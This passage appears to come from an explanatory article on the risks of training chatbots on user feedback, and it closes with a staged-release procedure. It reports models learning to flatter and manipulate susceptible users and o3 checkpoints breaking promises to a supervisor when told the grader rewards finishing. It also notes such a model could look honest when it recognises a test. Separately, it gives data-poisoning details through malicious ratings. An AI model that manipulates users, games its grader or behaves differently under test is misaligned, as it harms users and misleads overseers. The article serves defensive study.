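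Another language model played the users, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the simulated users' reactions were unrealistic, especially in the risky-activity setting. The study therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but it can't show how many there are. The problem also appeared in larger models, including Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

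Real logs suggest that such users exist. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. The most common cause was the model validating what the user already believed. Some users acted on these beliefs, for example by ending relationships, and most of those who did expressed continued belief instead of regret. One thanked Claude "for saving the day", which a feedback decoder would label as approval.

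Annotators are harder to target in this way. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later used a newer model, though it tested persuasion instead of manipulation of susceptible people. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. One of their two methods was filtered fine-tuning on the winning messages. They measured five kinds of harmful content, such as disinformation, for each model and method. The rate rose in 18 of the 20 cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

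Some of these increases may be due to chance. With filtered fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 to 15 of the 1,024 test products. Its rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts, which is hard to explain by chance. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts. Training for approval often increased deception in these tests, but not for every model and task.

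### Siding with the grader

In these experiments, harmful replies earned more reward than honest ones. Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what the developer intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in OpenAI's o3. They took checkpoints from a training run that developed the model's abilities without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would help it finish a programming task. The table shows how often each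 model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. In 14 programming tests about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints on average favored the grader's preferences over users' more than earlier ones did.

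The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, with rewards assigned by a program. If the rewards came from users' ratings, a similar model might pursue good ratings even against its developer's instructions, but the study didn't test this. The study does show why safety tests can mislead, because the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty was rewarded. It could therefore look trustworthy in a test if it recognised that it was being tested.

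### Deliberate poisoning

Some users may give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that someone with an ordinary account could use prompts and ratings to change what a model later told other users. After training on a mixture of honest and malicious ratings, small open models became more likely to accept invented facts and false financial news as true, and to choose insecure code. Their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

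The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 malicious examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without an attack. Ordinary ratings about other subjects don't contradict the false claim, so adding more of them does little to weaken the attack.

The attack was less reliable when the model had to answer in its own words. The model produced insecure code in 60% of such answers, but it repeated invented facts only when the team used far more malicious data. The attack was also much weaker with DPO than with KTO. Commercial products may have safeguards that these experiments lacked, and the main experiments didn't test any defences.

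### Risk in stored batches and live loops

A stored batch gives a developer time to remove duplicates, limit how much each user contributes, check suspicious ratings and test the new model before anyone uses it. These steps help against poisoning and careless labels. They do less against flattery, because even clean, sincere feedback reflects users' preference for agreement. The GPT-4o update went through offline tests and a live comparison, but its flattery still reached all users.

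A live loop such as Cursor's five-hour cycle releases many more versions to users and leaves little time to test each one. It can also correct faults sooner. If a product had a million conversations a day and a fault harmed 2% of them, the fault would affect about 4,200 conversations if it were reversed in five hours, but 80,000 if that took four days.

This advantage depends on measuring the right thing, as the reward hacking at Cursor and Meta showed. If user approval is the only measure, a fast loop will spread flattery faster. Speed also doesn't help much with harm that takes weeks to appear, such as the effects of a bad decision about a relationship.

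Frequent updates can also hide a gradual change. In the business plan example, the rate of praise for flawed plans rises from 20% to 25%, 31%, 37%, 44% and 51% over five rounds. A rule that stops training when the rate rises by 10 points from the previous version would never take effect. The same rule would stop training after the second round if it compared each version with the original model.

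A developer can detect errors quickly without training quickly. It can monitor live conversations every hour, keep the old model ready to restore, and train on screened batches once a week. For a general chatbot, where users often can't tell whether advice is good, this combination seems safer than continuous training. Continuous training is easier to justify in programming, where a broken result often shows up within minutes.

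### A release procedure

The developer first limits each user's influence by capping how many ratings or inferred labels one person can contribute to a round. If an attack needs 100 ratings, a cap of five forces the attacker to use 20 accounts instead of one. That example is a calculation, not an experimental result. Someone with many accounts could still get around the cap, so the developer should also look for groups of accounts that rate similar messages. A cap also helps when feedback is sincere. *Who's in Charge?* describes highly dependent users whose conversations ran to 300 exchanges or more. Without a cap, each of those conversations could supply hundreds of labels. Jin and colleagues also got a better model from many users' data than from a few users'.

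Developers should keep **separate safety data** that user ratings do not influence, and leave part of it out of training to use as a test. General safety data failed in the study by Williams and colleagues, which suggests that the examples need to match how people use the product. They should include pairs of identical requests from users with different backgrounds, to show whether the model treats susceptible people differently.

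Tests for flattery also need to record whether the user is right, because agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 prompts that record this, and their automated grader matched the majority of human labels in 92% of 299 test cases. For major releases, a developer can measure effects on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* tested participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India for changes in beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health.

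**Staged release.** After these tests, the developer gives the model to a small share of users. If users have a million conversations a day, 1% of traffic provides the 23,770 conversations needed for one side of the earlier live comparison in about two and a half days. In that time, a fault in 2% of conversations would affect about 475 of them, compared with about 48,000 if everyone had the new model.

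Rare harm takes longer to detect. If the update doubled the rate of severe reality distortion from the 0.076% found in Claude's logs, detecting the increase would take about 31,000 conversations in each group with an error-free classifier, by the sample-size formula used earlier. It would take about 167,000 if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless conversations. Reviewers can find problems sooner by reading more conversations about relationships. About 8% of these carried at least a moderate risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development.

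OpenAI's small live comparison shows that releasing a model in stages isn't enough to prevent harm if the developer measures only whether users like the model. People who volunteer for early testing may also differ from those most likely to be harmed.

Developers should decide in advance which results would make them stop, such as a rise in harmful agreement, a fall in justified refusals, or worse treatment of susceptible users in the paired tests. They should compare each new version with a fixed older model as well as the previous version. If expert testers are uneasy about a model, developers should pause its release until someone has investigated, because in OpenAI's case no other check showed signs of the problem. Higher approval shouldn't override any of these reasons to stop.

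The developer needs to keep the previous weights and system prompt ready, and practise restoring them, in case an update has to be rolled back. OpenAI's experience suggests preparing both a system prompt change, to reduce the harm within hours, and a full return to the old model, which took the company about a day.

The developer also has to set aside the feedback that the faulty version collected. Otherwise, users' approval of its flattery will enter the next training batch and could bring the behaviour back. The developer can identify this feedback only if the log records which version wrote each reply. Even a complete rollback can't undo what people have already done on a model's advice. *Who's in Charge?* found users who had sent messages drafted by the model to partners and relatives and immediately regretted it.
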